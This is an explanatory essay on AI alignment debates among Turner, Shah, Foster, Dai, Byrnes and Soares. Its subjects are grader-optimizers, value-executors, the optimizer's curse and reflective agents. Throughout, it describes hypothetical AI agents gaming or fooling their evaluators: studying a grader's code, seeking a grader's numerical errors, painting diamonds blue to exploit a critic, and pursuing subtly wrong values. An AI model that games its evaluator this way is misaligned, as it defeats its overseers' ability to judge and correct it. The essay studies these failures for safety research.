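The current score is 100. Running the press hotter would yield 60, so the agent rejects it. A second press would yield 190, so the agent adopts it, and the current score becomes 190. The agent then considers putting the photographs on the walls. The world model predicts 190 diamonds and a lot of paper, which doesn't improve the score, so the agent rejects this plan too. If it had used the naive grader's count as its score, it would have put up the photographs.

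But the agent gets this right only because its world model and its diamond shard both treat photographs correctly. If a further modification filled the warehouse with silicon carbide, a shard that had never encountered it might return 5,000, and the agent would adopt the plan. The program doesn't search for such plans, but it has no step that would reject one.

### Shah's objection

The pseudocode surprised Rohin Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary planner that chooses actions by their predicted results. The suggestions and the loop seem to serve only to produce plans that get a high number from the diamond shard. He asked why this didn't count as making a grader's output the main goal.

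The loop supports him because it adopts a new plan only if the score goes up, so it always holds the highest-scoring plan it has scored so far. This is argmax over the plans considered, and the optimizer's curse applies just as if the agent had listed those plans and picked the top one. The program's diamond shard also returns the kind of number that, according to the type-error argument, a shard need not have. So if a value-executor is safer than a grader-optimizer, the reason must be the plans it considers or what its score measures.

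Turner replied with an analogy to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the network's error. He claimed that it behaves very differently from a process that picks at random among all the weights with the lowest error, even though one could describe gradient descent as aiming for the lowest possible error. Shah thought that description was a decent approximation. Turner, passing on a point from Pope, cited distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. If the small network reaches a lower error this way than by ordinary training, then ordinary training missed better weights that were available. Similarly, an agent that improves its plan in small steps may never find the plan that would fool it most. Shah agreed that such details affect how a system behaves, but he didn't see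 which conclusion they changed.

He also set out what he wanted from a definition of grader-optimizers:

- It should include the agents that might plausibly result from proposals such as approval-directed agents, iterated amplification (a person works with copies of an AI to train a stronger one), debate (AIs argue in front of a human judge) and recursive reward modeling (AIs help people evaluate other AIs).
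- It should exclude Turner's pseudocode.
- It should imply a high probability of catastrophe, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to value-executors.

These demands are fair because Turner's advice to abandon such schemes needs a definition that covers all of them and excludes his own program.

Shah tried two definitions of a grader-optimizer. The first covers agents whose grader is complicit, meaning that the grader approves of plans to trick it. This excludes the pseudocode but leaves unclear whether approval-directed agents count, since their overseer may well disapprove of being tricked. The second covers agents whose planner thinks explicitly about the grader. But Turner expects capable value-executors to understand and protect their own evaluations, so this definition would include them too.

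Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how to distinguish grader-optimizers from other agents, which was partly why he had relied on examples. He offered a few more distinctions, though he didn't think any of them was sufficient. In one, a grader-optimizer plans around how the grader would evaluate a plan, whereas other agents just use the grader to bid plans up or down. This distinction doesn't answer Shah's objection, because the loop reaches the highest score it can find by bidding plans up and down.

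### Swapping diamonds for the grader's output

Shah asked what change to the pseudocode would turn it into a grader-optimizer. Turner's first answer was to replace the diamond shard, which looks up the number of diamonds in the predicted future. The new shard would instead look up the output of the diamond-grader, a separate part of the agent that evaluates diamond production. With the naive grader from the table, the new agent would cover its walls with photographs. Turner stressed that the new shard fools the grader rather than itself, because it aims for a high grader output and gets one.

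Shah responded that both agents choose plans using the output of a predictive model, which is the world model for the original agent and the world model combined with the grader for the new one. Both search equally hard, and both depend on some component detecting when a plan would trick an evaluator. If the diamond-grader could assess the whole plan and gave low scores to plans that would lead to its being tricked or replaced, the new agent might produce plenty of diamonds. Turner's argument therefore requires the grader to be much worse than the world model at detecting tricks, a quantitative claim he had not established.

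Shah considered two other changes to the program. An agent could stop sampling modifications and instead use brute force to search for the input its evaluator scores highest. This agent would be more likely to find an adversarial input, but Shah attributed that to the new search method, since the agent would still be scoring the same things. An agent could also score plans by what it predicts its evaluator will output in the future. It might then search the evaluator for a numerical error that makes it output infinity, which the original agent would refuse to do. Shah agreed that this change makes the agent worse, but he blamed a badly chosen grader, since a good one would give low scores to plans to search for its errors.

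Turner later corrected his answer. Replacing the shard is not enough, because the part that suggests plans would also be different. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans by different standards, and they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for high outputs from the diamond-grader would have learned tricks that work on the grader, and it would readily suggest studying the grader's code. If training had rewarded the agent for diamonds instead, it would have learned to suggest plans related to diamonds. Turner would be surprised if this second agent suggested attacking its own grader, although it might still stumble on a plan that fools the grader.

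This is Turner's best reply because it bases the difference on which plans the agent considers, and the loop doesn't specify those. In the press example, an agent that learned to make diamonds would seldom think of the photographs. Researchers could also test the reply's prediction about trained agents.

Shah accepted the description but said it didn't support Turner's conclusion. If the two agents differ because training rewarded them for different things, an argument that one is safer has to be about training. Turner had compared the motives of finished agents, not their training. Shah's original question, how developers would get the values they want and not slightly different ones, was still open.

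Turner suggested that they now agreed on at least two cases: the pseudocode is not a grader-optimizer with respect to its own diamond score, and an approval-directed agent is one with respect to human approval. Shah did not accept this, because he had no coherent concept of a grader-optimizer that gave both answers. Without one, he couldn't tell whether he disputed the claim that grader-optimizers are dangerous or the claim that the proposals would produce them. Turner guessed that they differed mostly about how hard it would be to train each kind of agent. He rated grader-optimizers "very very hard" to train and value-executors moderate to hard, and he thought Shah would rate both hard.

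### Which factor decides

Foster offered a definition that comes closer to what Shah asked for. It classifies agents by what their choices ultimately depend on. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test AI agents, the player has to reach a coin. If someone moves the coin, an agent whose choices depend on the coin's location will follow it, while an agent whose choices depend on the distance to the right-hand corner will still go to the corner. The two agents may behave identically until the coin is moved, so one has to examine how they decide. By this standard, a grader-optimizer's choices depend on what it thinks the grader would output, while a value-executor's choices depend on what it thinks would happen to the things it values.

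Under this definition, the pseudocode is a value-executor because its choices depend on predicted diamonds, and an approval-directed agent is a grader-optimizer because its choices depend on a predicted rating. The definition therefore meets Shah's first two demands.

Foster met the third by counting the things that have to go right. Developers who want diamonds from a grader-optimizer must make its choices depend on the grader's output and also find a grader that it can't exploit. With a value-executor, they only have to make its choices depend on diamonds. Its judgment doesn't need to be perfect. Someone might trick it into making cubic zirconia, a common imitation, but it would try to avoid such mistakes, and the developers could leave it to improve its own judgment. The value-executor needs an accurate concept of diamonds, and the grader-optimizer needs one of the grader. Foster expected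 these to be about equally hard to teach.

Shah accepted that this was a valid reason to lean towards value-executors, but he thought that both tasks depended on judging an AI's plans accurately. He argued that developers who can't do this will instill the wrong values, and that if they can do it, they already have a robust grader. He called this argument loose, and noted that an 80 percent solution might be enough to instill values while a grader-optimizer might require one better than 99 percent. This is a large concession, because Turner's case is that a grader used in training doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one that a capable agent is trying to exploit, and Shah's argument doesn't rule that out.

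Foster eventually agreed that the advantage of value-executors was not obvious, but he still found them more promising. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would currently pick grader-optimizers. People don't yet know what they want an AI to value, and they might prefer an AI that follows a process they trust, such as helping them work out what those values should be.

### Sampling and matters of degree

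Foster and others also argued about whether sampling a plausible plan differs from searching for the best one. One commenter compared human planning to an image generator that starts from what is plausible and nudges it towards what someone asked for. Another replied that this is basically maximization with a penalty. Suppose P(x) is the probability that the agent would think of plan x, and u(x) is the plan's utility. Let Q be the distribution over plans that maximizes the average of u minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which measures how far Q departs from P. Q then gives each plan a probability proportional to P(x) times e^u(x), so sampling from Q solves a maximization problem. Foster answered that the solution to this problem is a distribution, and that a single plan drawn from it doesn't maximize anything. For example, if P gives plan A a 90 percent chance and plan B a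 10 percent chance, and their utilities are 0 and 2, Q chooses B about 45 percent of the time, whereas argmax always chooses B. A third commenter expected that sampling from the language model GPT-3 would usually give a reasonable essay in praise of a company, but that searching for the highest-scoring essay would tend to give the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. The commenter who had proposed the equivalence explained that the divergence penalty applies to the whole distribution and can't be rewritten as a penalty on a single text. But they added that sampling gives less protection when utilities vary enormously, and that these are the most important cases. If the agent would think of a fooling plan only once in a billion tries, but the plan's utility is 30 points above all the others, Q chooses it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

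Another commenter doubted that there are two distinct kinds of agent. The value-executors in Turner's examples combine several properties. They look for plans close to familiar ones, use learned rules of thumb to suggest plans, can predict their own lapses, and have goals that people want them to have. An agent can have some of these properties without the others, and each is a matter of degree. The commenter thought that dividing agents sharply into grader-optimizers and value-executors made it harder to see which property prevents which problem.

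Turner agreed that alignment researchers should think more about mechanisms and less about words. But he still saw a natural category, because grader-optimizers look for plans in order to get high evaluations, while value-executors find highly rated plans as a side effect of their thinking. He also doubted that closeness to familiar plans was the right way to describe value-executors, because they might come up with very strange and impressive plans.

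The pseudocode suggests that the commenter is right about the danger, even if Foster's definition makes a clear distinction. If someone increased the five suggested modifications to five million and drew them from an ever wider range, the program would gradually turn from something like Turner planning his day into something like the argmax he warns against. It would still count diamonds, so it would remain a value-executor under Foster's definition, but it would become more likely to find the plan with the silicon carbide. Turner answers that an agent that understood this about itself would choose not to search so widely.

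## Would an agent that understands itself avoid ideas that fool it?

A *reflective agent* can predict the results of its own thinking and choose what to think about next. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner (2022) argued that such an agent would avoid most adversarial inputs to its own values without any special safeguard. If it wants diamonds and foresees that a line of thought would trick it into making fewer, its desire for diamonds gives it a reason not to start.

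### Thinking as something the agent chooses

Turner imagines the first day of school for value-child, whose mother has made him care about working hard. His friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. Value-child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during math class and learn less, so he brings up a homework problem and walks away. He acts before anything has gone wrong, based on a prediction about his own thinking.

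On Turner's account, an agent's values steer all its decisions, including decisions about what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds can use the same world model to predict what will happen to graphite in a press and whether five more minutes of thought would improve its plan. So it will choose the lines of thought that it expects to lead to diamonds.

The harder case is a plan that would fool the agent as soon as the agent examined it. Suppose the plan involves imagining, in full detail, a superintelligence so persuasive that it talks the agent into building it. If the agent worked through this plan, it would be convinced, and its diamond shard would return an enormous score, which Turner writes as INT_MAX, the largest integer a variable can hold. But before it starts, the agent can use its world model to predict, from a rough description of the plan, that it would fall for the argument,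 build the superintelligence and end up with few diamonds. Turner therefore gives the thought of evaluating the plan a score of −1. The same shard returns both scores, but the first is for the future the fooled agent would imagine and the second is for the future the agent expects now. Research into better ways of making diamonds scores higher than −1, so the agent thinks about that instead.

Turner also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself while he is elsewhere, his kindness is enough to keep him away from the house. His values don't have to be good in every situation if he can predict and avoid the situations where they aren't.

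A grader-optimizer could have the same self-knowledge and use it to seek out ideas that fool its grader. Evaluation-child can predict that if he studies the flaws in his model of his mother, he will find a plan that the model rates at 10 million. He wants that rating, so he turns to the symbols on the blackboard sooner. Self-knowledge therefore protects an agent only if the agent already wants something other than the score.

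### Choosing how to search

Charles Foster made the same point with an imaginary Python error report, which shows which function had called which when a program stopped unexpectedly. In Foster's report, the main program has called an agent's deliberation function. The agent has listed every possible plan, including adversarial inputs, and passed the list to argmax, which is working through it. Somebody interrupts the program just after the grader begins to predict the consequences of one plan.

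At every level of this trace, the agent considers what would happen if it carried out some plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by this method. Foster thought an agent that did consider this would correctly predict that argmax over all plans would return a plan that fools the grader, and would drop the method as harmful to its own interests. He suggested that a future language model might only need to read an article about the optimizer's curse to understand this.

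Someone who discussed the argument with Turner in a shared document doubted that knowing about the curse helps an agent. They argued that an agent that knows its best-looking option is probably overrated still has no better choice, so it has to accept the curse. Turner replied that a small error is different from a maximal one, and that an agent with some understanding of its own decisions can stick to plans it is less likely to misjudge. As Smith and Winkler's correction showed, knowing about errors in general does little to help an agent choose. The agent has to know which kinds of plans it misjudges most, which it would not learn from an article about the curse.

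An agent that chooses a search method is also choosing between scored options, so the curse applies there too. It is much milder than in a search over every possible plan, but it stays mild only while the agent considers few methods and doesn't badly misjudge any of them.

### What the agent checks itself against

An agent that distrusts its own evaluations must have some idea of what a correct one would be. In Vivek Hebbar's framework, the standard is the ideal utility function, U_ideal, that the agent's everyday evaluator, Eval, tries to approximate. Suppose the agent uses Eval to judge the plan "search widely and do whatever Eval scores highest". The agent knows roughly how Eval works, so it predicts that the search would find something that scores well on Eval and badly on U_ideal. Eval therefore gives the plan a low score, and the agent doesn't carry it out. The framework also explains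 why an agent would want to improve its judgment. The agent will replace Eval with a new evaluator, Eval2, if it expects Eval2 to approximate U_ideal better.

One participant found this tempting but didn't know what their own ideal function was. A candidate was *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But the participant had first read about it in a blog post, and asked what they could have been approximating before that. They believed in adversarial inputs simply because they had done things they later regretted and had watched other people fall for propaganda.

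Another commenter turned this into a framework with two evaluations, one made in advance and one in hindsight. For example, someone persuades a man that he would like coffee, so he rates the idea highly, but then he drinks some and finds it disgusting. His first evaluation was wrong by the standard of his second, so we can call it a mistake without appealing to an ideal function. But hindsight is a poor guide to plans that can't be undone, and it can also be corrupted, as when a man joins a cult and may approve of the decision for the rest of his life.

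Turner thinks shards make the ideal function unnecessary, and he explains the same behavior without it. The diamond agent avoids a deceptive line of thought because it predicts that following it would lead to fewer diamonds, and it improves its judgment because it predicts that doing so would lead to more. This explanation is simpler than Hebbar's, and it is enough when the agent would be deceived about what will happen. But this kind of prediction doesn't protect the agent against a mistake in the value itself. If the diamond shard responds to silicon carbide as strongly as to diamond, the agent will count a predicted warehouse full of silicon carbide as a success and have no reason to avoid the thoughts that lead there.

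The argument also led Turner to criticize how researchers had posed the diamond problem. Arbital's page offers a simplified version in which the agent is *unreflective*. It runs on an unlimited computer, separate from the world it acts on, and doesn't have to reason about its own thinking. The page suggests that the main remaining difficulty would be identifying diamonds in whatever terms the agent uses to describe the world. Turner replied that these assumptions, meant to make the problem easier, may have made it unsolvable. If real agents escape the worst of the curse by choosing what to think about, then assuming an agent that can't make that choice rules out the solution.

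This complaint about the simplified problem is fair, but it doesn't solve the original one. Turner acknowledged that he had no satisfying pseudocode for a reflective planner. The program he wrote loops through suggested modifications, but has no step that rejects a line of thought in advance. His evidence that reflective agents can work is that some already exist, namely people.

### Do people manage it?

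Wei Dai thought that people were evidence against Turner's view. They too choose what to think about and would rather not fool themselves, yet they often fall for scams, join cults, and invent harmful ideologies. He asked whether an agent that avoids searching part of the space of plans still risks finding an adversarial plan in the rest. Turner agreed that there was a risk and asked how large it was, but neither of them could say.

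They disagreed about where the bad ideas come from. Turner pointed out that most of Dai's cases involve other people who shape ideas to win followers. An agent that goes wrong because somebody manipulates it hasn't searched for ways to fool itself. Dai replied that some ideologies, possibly including Scientology, are deliberately shaped this way, but that many come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

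Turner partly conceded, saying he now thought dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, and asked for something to read. Dai suggested looking up *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, which he said he hadn't read, and the religious group Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997. Nobody doubted that groups of people can believe terrible things, and these examples don't show how often a sincere thinker arrives at such a belief without a manipulator's help.

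Turner added that selection has presumably shaped the major religions, with the more persuasive ideas spreading whether or not anyone planned it. He meant this to support his view that outside pressure is responsible. It also suggests a danger for an AI that runs as many copies and passes conclusions between them, because the most persuasive conclusions could spread the same way.

Dai worried mainly about scale. He argued that to be as capable as a human society, an AI might have to do as much thinking as a whole society does, and so would come across as many dangerous ideas. It might come across more, because it would think about less familiar things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one line of thought in 100,000 leads to a harmful idea that fools the thinker. A person who follows 1,000 lines of thought in a lifetime has about a 1 percent chance of being fooled. An AI that follows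 a million should expect to be fooled about ten times. To reduce its risk to 1 percent, it would have to recognize and avoid 99.9 percent of the dangerous lines before following them.

Dai raised this after Turner said that human lapses didn't seem important to his original point that a grader-optimizer or a brute-force search over plans will fail. Turner may be right about those designs, but Dai was asking whether an agent that doesn't look for adversarial inputs is safe. His objection still applies to that question. Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning consists of, so that an AI could safely think any thought, or at least know which ones are dangerous. He didn't claim to know how to do it.

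### Reading what others have written

Dai's comparison with charity funders tests the argument differently. A well-meaning funder can decide not to dream up proposals that would fool her, but she still has to read the ones other people send, and choosing her own thoughts carefully doesn't help much with those.

Turner accepts that value-child is vulnerable in such conditions. If somebody who wanted the child to do as little work as possible controlled everything he saw, Turner would expect the child's thinking to run into adversarial inputs. An AI that reads email, negotiates with companies or works alongside other AIs may face a mild version of this all day. Turner claims that its designers shouldn't build another adversary into the AI when it will already meet some outside.

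Even without outside manipulators, one part of an agent can mislead another. Turner imagines a shard for luxury goods that wants a golden laptop. It wins the altruism shard's support for buying one by stressing that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. In people, this is called motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach a settlement. He gives no evidence for this, and clever people are not obviously less prone to motivated reasoning.

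### Errors the agent cannot foresee

An agent can avoid only the mistakes it can predict. A commenter imagined that value-child reads some popular neuroscience and concludes that he gets distracted because nobody has operated on his brain. He asks a friend to operate, and the operation kills him. His world model was wrong about what the friend could do, and he didn't know that, so he didn't foresee the danger. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, and maintained only that value-child wouldn't be looking for it.

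Another commenter argued that knowing which plans are adversarial, well enough to leave them out of the search, would be about half of solving alignment. An agent with limited time has to leave out most plans anyway, but there is no reason the plans it leaves out should be the ones that would fool it. A third commenter asked why starting from a few trusted plans and adding more should be safer than starting from all plans and removing the bad ones. Both approaches need a way to tell good plans from bad at the boundary.

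Turner had told people who hoped to protect a grader that he saw no reason why a clean rule for excluding adversarial plans should exist. He can consistently expect a reflective agent to avoid such plans without a clean rule if a rough one is enough. A rough rule may be enough because no part of the agent is trying to get around it, so it only has to keep the agent from adopting adversarial plans by accident.

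But ordinary work can conflict with the rule too. In one commenter's example, an AI that runs fleets of diamond factories finds it could produce slightly more by letting in some impurities. At that scale, even a 0.001 percent gain is worth having, so the AI has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. Its search for efficiency leads it to the cases where its concept of diamond is least clear, because it can gain the most there, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. It can stop and think about the concept, as the commenter supposed it would, but then it is working to make its evaluation more robust, which Turner's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

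### A planner that learns from its evaluator

Training may also teach an agent to exploit its own evaluations, even if it never decides to. In *actor-critic* training, one network, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Those estimates help determine which of the actor's habits grow stronger. One of Turner's opponents argued that the actor therefore absorbs a lot of information about the critic, including its mistakes. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will push the actor harder towards blue ones. If the actor then has access to blue paint, it may start painting diamonds blue without inspecting the critic or even knowing that the critic exists.

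A defender of Turner's view replied with the example of an agent that was rewarded in training for getting paid for tasks. Its critic might give a very high value to a room full of counterfeit money. But if the agent never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never rewarded it for doing so, and the actor never learned to pursue it. The actor learned to care about things that came before reward, such as whether it was making progress on the task. Thinking about what its critic would rate highly would be less useful for earning a million dollars than looking for available work, so training would tend to weaken that habit if it ever arose.

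Each example supports its author's conclusion because of what happened in training. The agent had collected blue diamonds, so the critic's mistake could shape its habits, but it had never made counterfeit money. The reply therefore works well for errors that never came up in training but poorly for those that training repeatedly rewarded, and an intelligent actor may carry a preference for blue into situations its designers never considered. The critic in this debate also doubted that the actor's imperfect copy of the evaluator would happen to leave out exactly the parts that were wrong.

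The defender gave an analogy from image generation. Suppose a program generates 10,000 pictures with a network that has learned to produce realistic faces, then keeps the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. The defender was willing to bet that all five would be faces, because the network hardly ever produces the kind of noise that fools the detector. The other side agreed, but said this depends on how many pictures the program generates. If one picture in a million fooled the detector, 10,000 pictures would have about a 1 percent chance of including one, while 100 million would include about a hundred. Similarly, an agent whose habits suggest sensible plans is protected from plans that would fool it, but this protection weakens as it considers more plans.

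### Staying the same while getting smarter

Turner raised this problem himself, in an imagined conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The imagined Soares grants that an AI might come to care about diamonds, but objects that as it improves itself, getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which should bring the curse back. Turner answers that the agent, like its designers, doesn't want it to become "smart" in a way that leaves it deluded, because it would then make fewer diamonds. If the agent can predict that an upgrade would have this effect, it will reject the upgrade.

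The imagined Soares concludes that the AI still has to solve the alignment problem, this time for its successors. Turner accepts this but thinks the AI's problem is easier than ours, because the AI would have advantages that human designers lack. His answer assumes that training has already gone well. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story in which an AI cares about diamonds while it is still stupid and still cares about them after it becomes smart. He said he had made up many of the details and that real uncertainties remained, such as how to make sure the AI learns a certain concept early enough.

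A reply to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* defends the part of the story in which the agent keeps its values. If an agent decides mainly by how many diamonds will result, and it considers adopting a fixed utility function that wouldn't produce diamonds, it will see this and refuse. The reply admits that things can go wrong, and it assumes that the diamond shard is strong when the agent reconciles its values. It also assumes that the agent knows what the change would do, since an agent that misunderstands an upgrade can accept it with good intentions.

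One participant suggested that an AI could avoid the problem by deploying exact copies of itself, or versions with a little further training, instead of designing a successor from scratch. An exact copy has the same values but is no smarter. A thousand copies can do a thousand times as much thinking, which is the situation Dai worried about. Further training might make a copy smarter, but it changes the network, so the AI would have to check whether the values had changed too. Another participant expected a strongly superintelligent AI to find such checks easy. The difficult upgrades would then be the earlier ones, which the AI has to judge before it is intelligent enough to judge them well. If its values stay unchanged through every upgrade, any mistake in the original values will remain.

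## Can slightly wrong values bring disaster even if the agent never fools itself?

Rohin Shah grants that the argument for catastrophe would not apply to an AI with good values. But he objects that training may produce values that are only almost good, and that an AI with such values can do terrible harm by competently pursuing what it wants, without making anything it would regard as a mistake.

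### Three values that are almost right

Turner's value-child cares about working hard. Shah asked why the mother wouldn't instead get an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. As long as the school sets the timetable, the two boys may behave alike. Once they can choose their own courses, almost-value-child enrolls in harder and harder ones, and his grades keep falling. He isn't deceived, since he correctly predicts that each course will be harder than the last and takes it for that reason. Thinking about his own thinking doesn't protect him, because he foresees nothing he would want to avoid.

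An AI trained to make diamonds could also end up wanting something else. In one of Shah's cases, the developers reward a picture of a diamond by mistake, and the AI learns to value such pictures. In another, the AI makes diamonds every time, but the thought that leads it to make them is "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". The reward strengthens that thought, and much later the AI fills the universe with clear quartz. A more careful grader would have prevented the first failure but not the second, because every reward in the second case was correct. To prevent the quartz outcome, the developers would have had to present the AI with quartz during training and withhold the reward, or notice which thought they were strengthening.

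Suppose an AI values silicon carbide, a worthless diamond look-alike, as much as diamond. Suppose also that the energy needed to make one ton of diamond can make ten tons of silicon carbide (the numbers are invented). If the AI cares only about the total weight, it makes no diamonds, even though one of the two things it values is exactly what its designers wanted. If it cares less about each further ton of the same material, it makes both. For example, if it values each material by the square root of the amount, it spends one eleventh of its energy on diamonds. So whether a partly right value is useful to the designers depends on how the AI weighs the parts of that value against each other.

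### The conflict that moves off-stage

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued that these cases all involve a mismatch between two concepts of the same goal. Suppose he wants diamonds as he understands them and tries to build an AI that wants the same, but the AI ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them. Where the two concepts differ, the AI may do something that looks to Byrnes like exploiting an edge case and to the AI like a clever new way of making diamonds. With a grader-optimizer, the mismatch is between his concept and the grader's, which Byrnes considered the same problem. He argued that the conflict remains in Turner's design, which seems free of it only because one can temporarily forget that the programmer exists.

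We can put this in terms of the optimizer's curse. Let V be a plan's value to the designers, and let D be how much more the AI values it than they do. The AI looks for plans with a high V + D, so the plan it picks will tend to have a high D, just as the winner in Smith and Winkler's comparison tends to have a positive error. This happens even if the AI knows nothing about V. The same limits apply. The designers lose little if D is small for every plan the AI can reach, but a wider search can be disastrous if D is largest for plans that are terrible for them.

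Turner denies that a value-executor searches for the difference between its values and ours. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that Turner will overrate or dislike. Turner agrees that some agents will reliably choose plans that are bad for people, such as an AI that wants paperclips in a world where people value love. But he attributes the harm to the AI taking power away from people to make paperclips, and he thinks calling this an optimizer's curse is misleading. He is right about the child's motives, but Byrnes's objection is about results, and an agent can select for plans on which its values and ours differ even if it doesn't want them to differ.

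Charles Foster defended Turner on the same ground. He said that an AI with somewhat wrong values has no incentive to widen the gap between its values and human ones. If anything, it will try to keep its values from drifting, because drift would get in the way of what it wants now. Shah replaced the AI's values in Foster's paragraph with a grader's evaluations of diamond production, and human values with real diamonds, then asked which sentence had become false. A grader-optimizer is indifferent to the diamonds, as almost-value-child is indifferent to his grades, so it doesn't prefer high ratings with few diamonds to equally high ratings with many.

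Shah's substitution shows that motive alone doesn't separate the two designs, but it doesn't show how far each child's goal is from what his mother wants. Evaluation-child gives up schoolwork for symbols on a blackboard, while almost-value-child's goal is much closer to hers, and she may be able to live with the result.

### How wrong can the values be?

Turner's main reply is that many changes to a value make little difference to what an agent does. For example, an agent that lost one of the small rules behind its taste for candy would act much the same. He also points out that people's values shift all the time, yet many people go on loving their mothers. He thinks critics hold values to a standard that only graders have to meet.

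Shah had not claimed that values must be perfect, and he doesn't think graders must be either. He was worried about errors that change what the AI pursues. An AI that loses one of its rules about diamonds still wants diamonds, but an AI whose rules favor pictures of diamonds will put all its planning ability into making pictures. Turner says that values steer the search for plans and that nothing searches against them. Shah replied that wrong values are dangerous precisely because they will steer the search.

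Neither Turner nor Shah would worry much about an AI that had Shah's present values instead of the values he would hold after long reflection. Turner took this as a sign that value-executors tolerate differences in values well. Shah gave a narrower reason. A careful, reflective agent with enough power will tend to bring about what it would want after reflection, because that is what it is trying to do. So an AI with Shah's present values would probably bring about an outcome Shah would like, but an AI with its own, slightly different values would bring about one that the AI would like. The case therefore shows that people can tolerate the gap between a person's present and considered values, but not that they can tolerate the gap between a person's values and a trained network's.

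A reader of Turner's essay argued that precision matters most for the values people care about most. An AI trained to value humans might decide to kill everyone and preserve their history, or to keep everyone alive but comatose. It might hold firm views on whether copying a mind into a computer counts as death. Nothing fools the AI in any of these cases. Valuing humans is a vague concept, and a powerful agent has to settle cases that people have never settled. The diamond example doesn't show this difficulty, because diamond has a chemical definition.

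Turner also accepts that some small changes to a value may shift behavior abruptly. He argues that many changes are harmless, but until someone finds out which ones aren't, developers can't tell from his argument whether theirs is. Another critic thought it quite plausible that training produces good values so easily that most choices along the way work out, but he asked how anyone would find that out before relying on it.

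### One problem or two?

Foster thought Shah was confusing how an agent should think with how developers get it to think that way. Turner's critique was about the first. Training can go wrong whichever kind of agent the developers aim for, so Foster didn't see why the risk of wrong values should count against value-executors in particular. Shah answered that people care about the outcome, which depends on both, and that comparing designs without considering training can favor the wrong one.

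Shah challenged Foster to describe a failure of a grader-optimizer that Shah could not match with a similar failure of a value-executor. What the agents "care about" would count only if it led to a bad outcome. In his example of a matching pair, Bob the grader-optimizer alters his own brain so that he feels he has lots of diamonds. Bob the value-executor always saw diamonds when he was rewarded, so he came to value the sight of them, and he alters his brain so that he sees them everywhere.

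Foster answered by counting the things that have to go right. There is one for a value-executor and two for a grader-optimizer, which also needs a grader that it can't exploit. Shah accepted the count but not the assumption that developers should work on each difficulty separately. He saw both as symptoms of one problem, the difficulty of judging a model's plans accurately.

Shah's quartz example shows a gap in this argument. Developers who judged every plan correctly by its results would still have rewarded the thought about pretty, transparent rocks, and so instilled the wrong value. Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding the reasons behind a model's decisions. That understanding would have let the developers see which thought they were about to reward and catch the mistake. Shah replied that he counted it as part of judging a plan accurately. His argument holds on that broad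 reading, and he and Foster largely agreed about what researchers should work on.

Instilling a value may still be a much smaller task than building a grader that a capable agent can't exploit. A defender of Turner's view argued that rewards in training have to be right only in the situations the AI actually meets, until it is smart enough to steer its own training. Developers could check 10,000 training episodes by hand, but a grader has to be right about every plan a grader-optimizer might think of. This seems to be the best argument for Foster's side. However, it works only if the quartz problem is rare, because the AI must learn the intended value from a small sample of situations, and correct rewards don't guarantee that it will.

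Shah also doubted that developers could stop worrying once training was over. He compared a value-executor growing smarter to a person who can now edit their own brain. He thought several people with that ability would carelessly destroy themselves. To use such a power well, an agent would have to reflect on its values and consider beforehand how each change might affect them. A good grader could make a grader-optimizer equally careful, so Shah saw no clear advantage for either design.

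Foster still preferred value-executors because of the supervision a grader-optimizer would need. Even if people had excellent tools for reading its thoughts, he argued, a grader-optimizer would want only high ratings. People would have to watch it for as long as they used it, and it would have no desire for their checks to succeed. Foster would rather use the same tools during training to make the agent want the right things. Shah found this reasonable, but objected that people don't yet know what those things are. They were left with a practical disagreement about whether it is riskier to depend on permanent supervision or to commit to a set of values early.

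Turner tried to find where he and Shah disagreed by estimating how hard each of them would consider each step. His estimates of Shah's views are guesses.

| Step | Design | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the intended way of thinking into the agent | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Value-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from an agent that thinks that way | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
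| | Value-executor | Hard | Hard |

Turner guessed that Shah gives value-executors a slight advantage in the second step. Shah himself was more cautious, saying he was uncertain which design gets worse more gradually as its values or its grader become less accurate. None of the estimates is based on an experiment.

### Soares on the diamond plan

Nate Soares made a harsher criticism in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He was responding to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, in which Turner described how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it when it reaches them. Soares expected three things to go wrong.

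1. An AI trained only on finding diamonds would never learn to think well. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but the rewards would then also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.
2. Its goal about diamonds would come with near misses. It might value glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds.
3. Once it was smart enough to reflect, it would have to settle the conflicts among all these goals, and small differences in how it did so could lead to very different results.

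Soares illustrated the third problem with an example about people. Someone who could never kill 100,000 people one after another might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant strangers, or that the people nearby don't matter so much either. People don't always resolve such conflicts in favor of the stronger feeling. A man may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet give it up after thinking it over. Soares concluded that the AI would probably fill the universe with something that isn't diamond.

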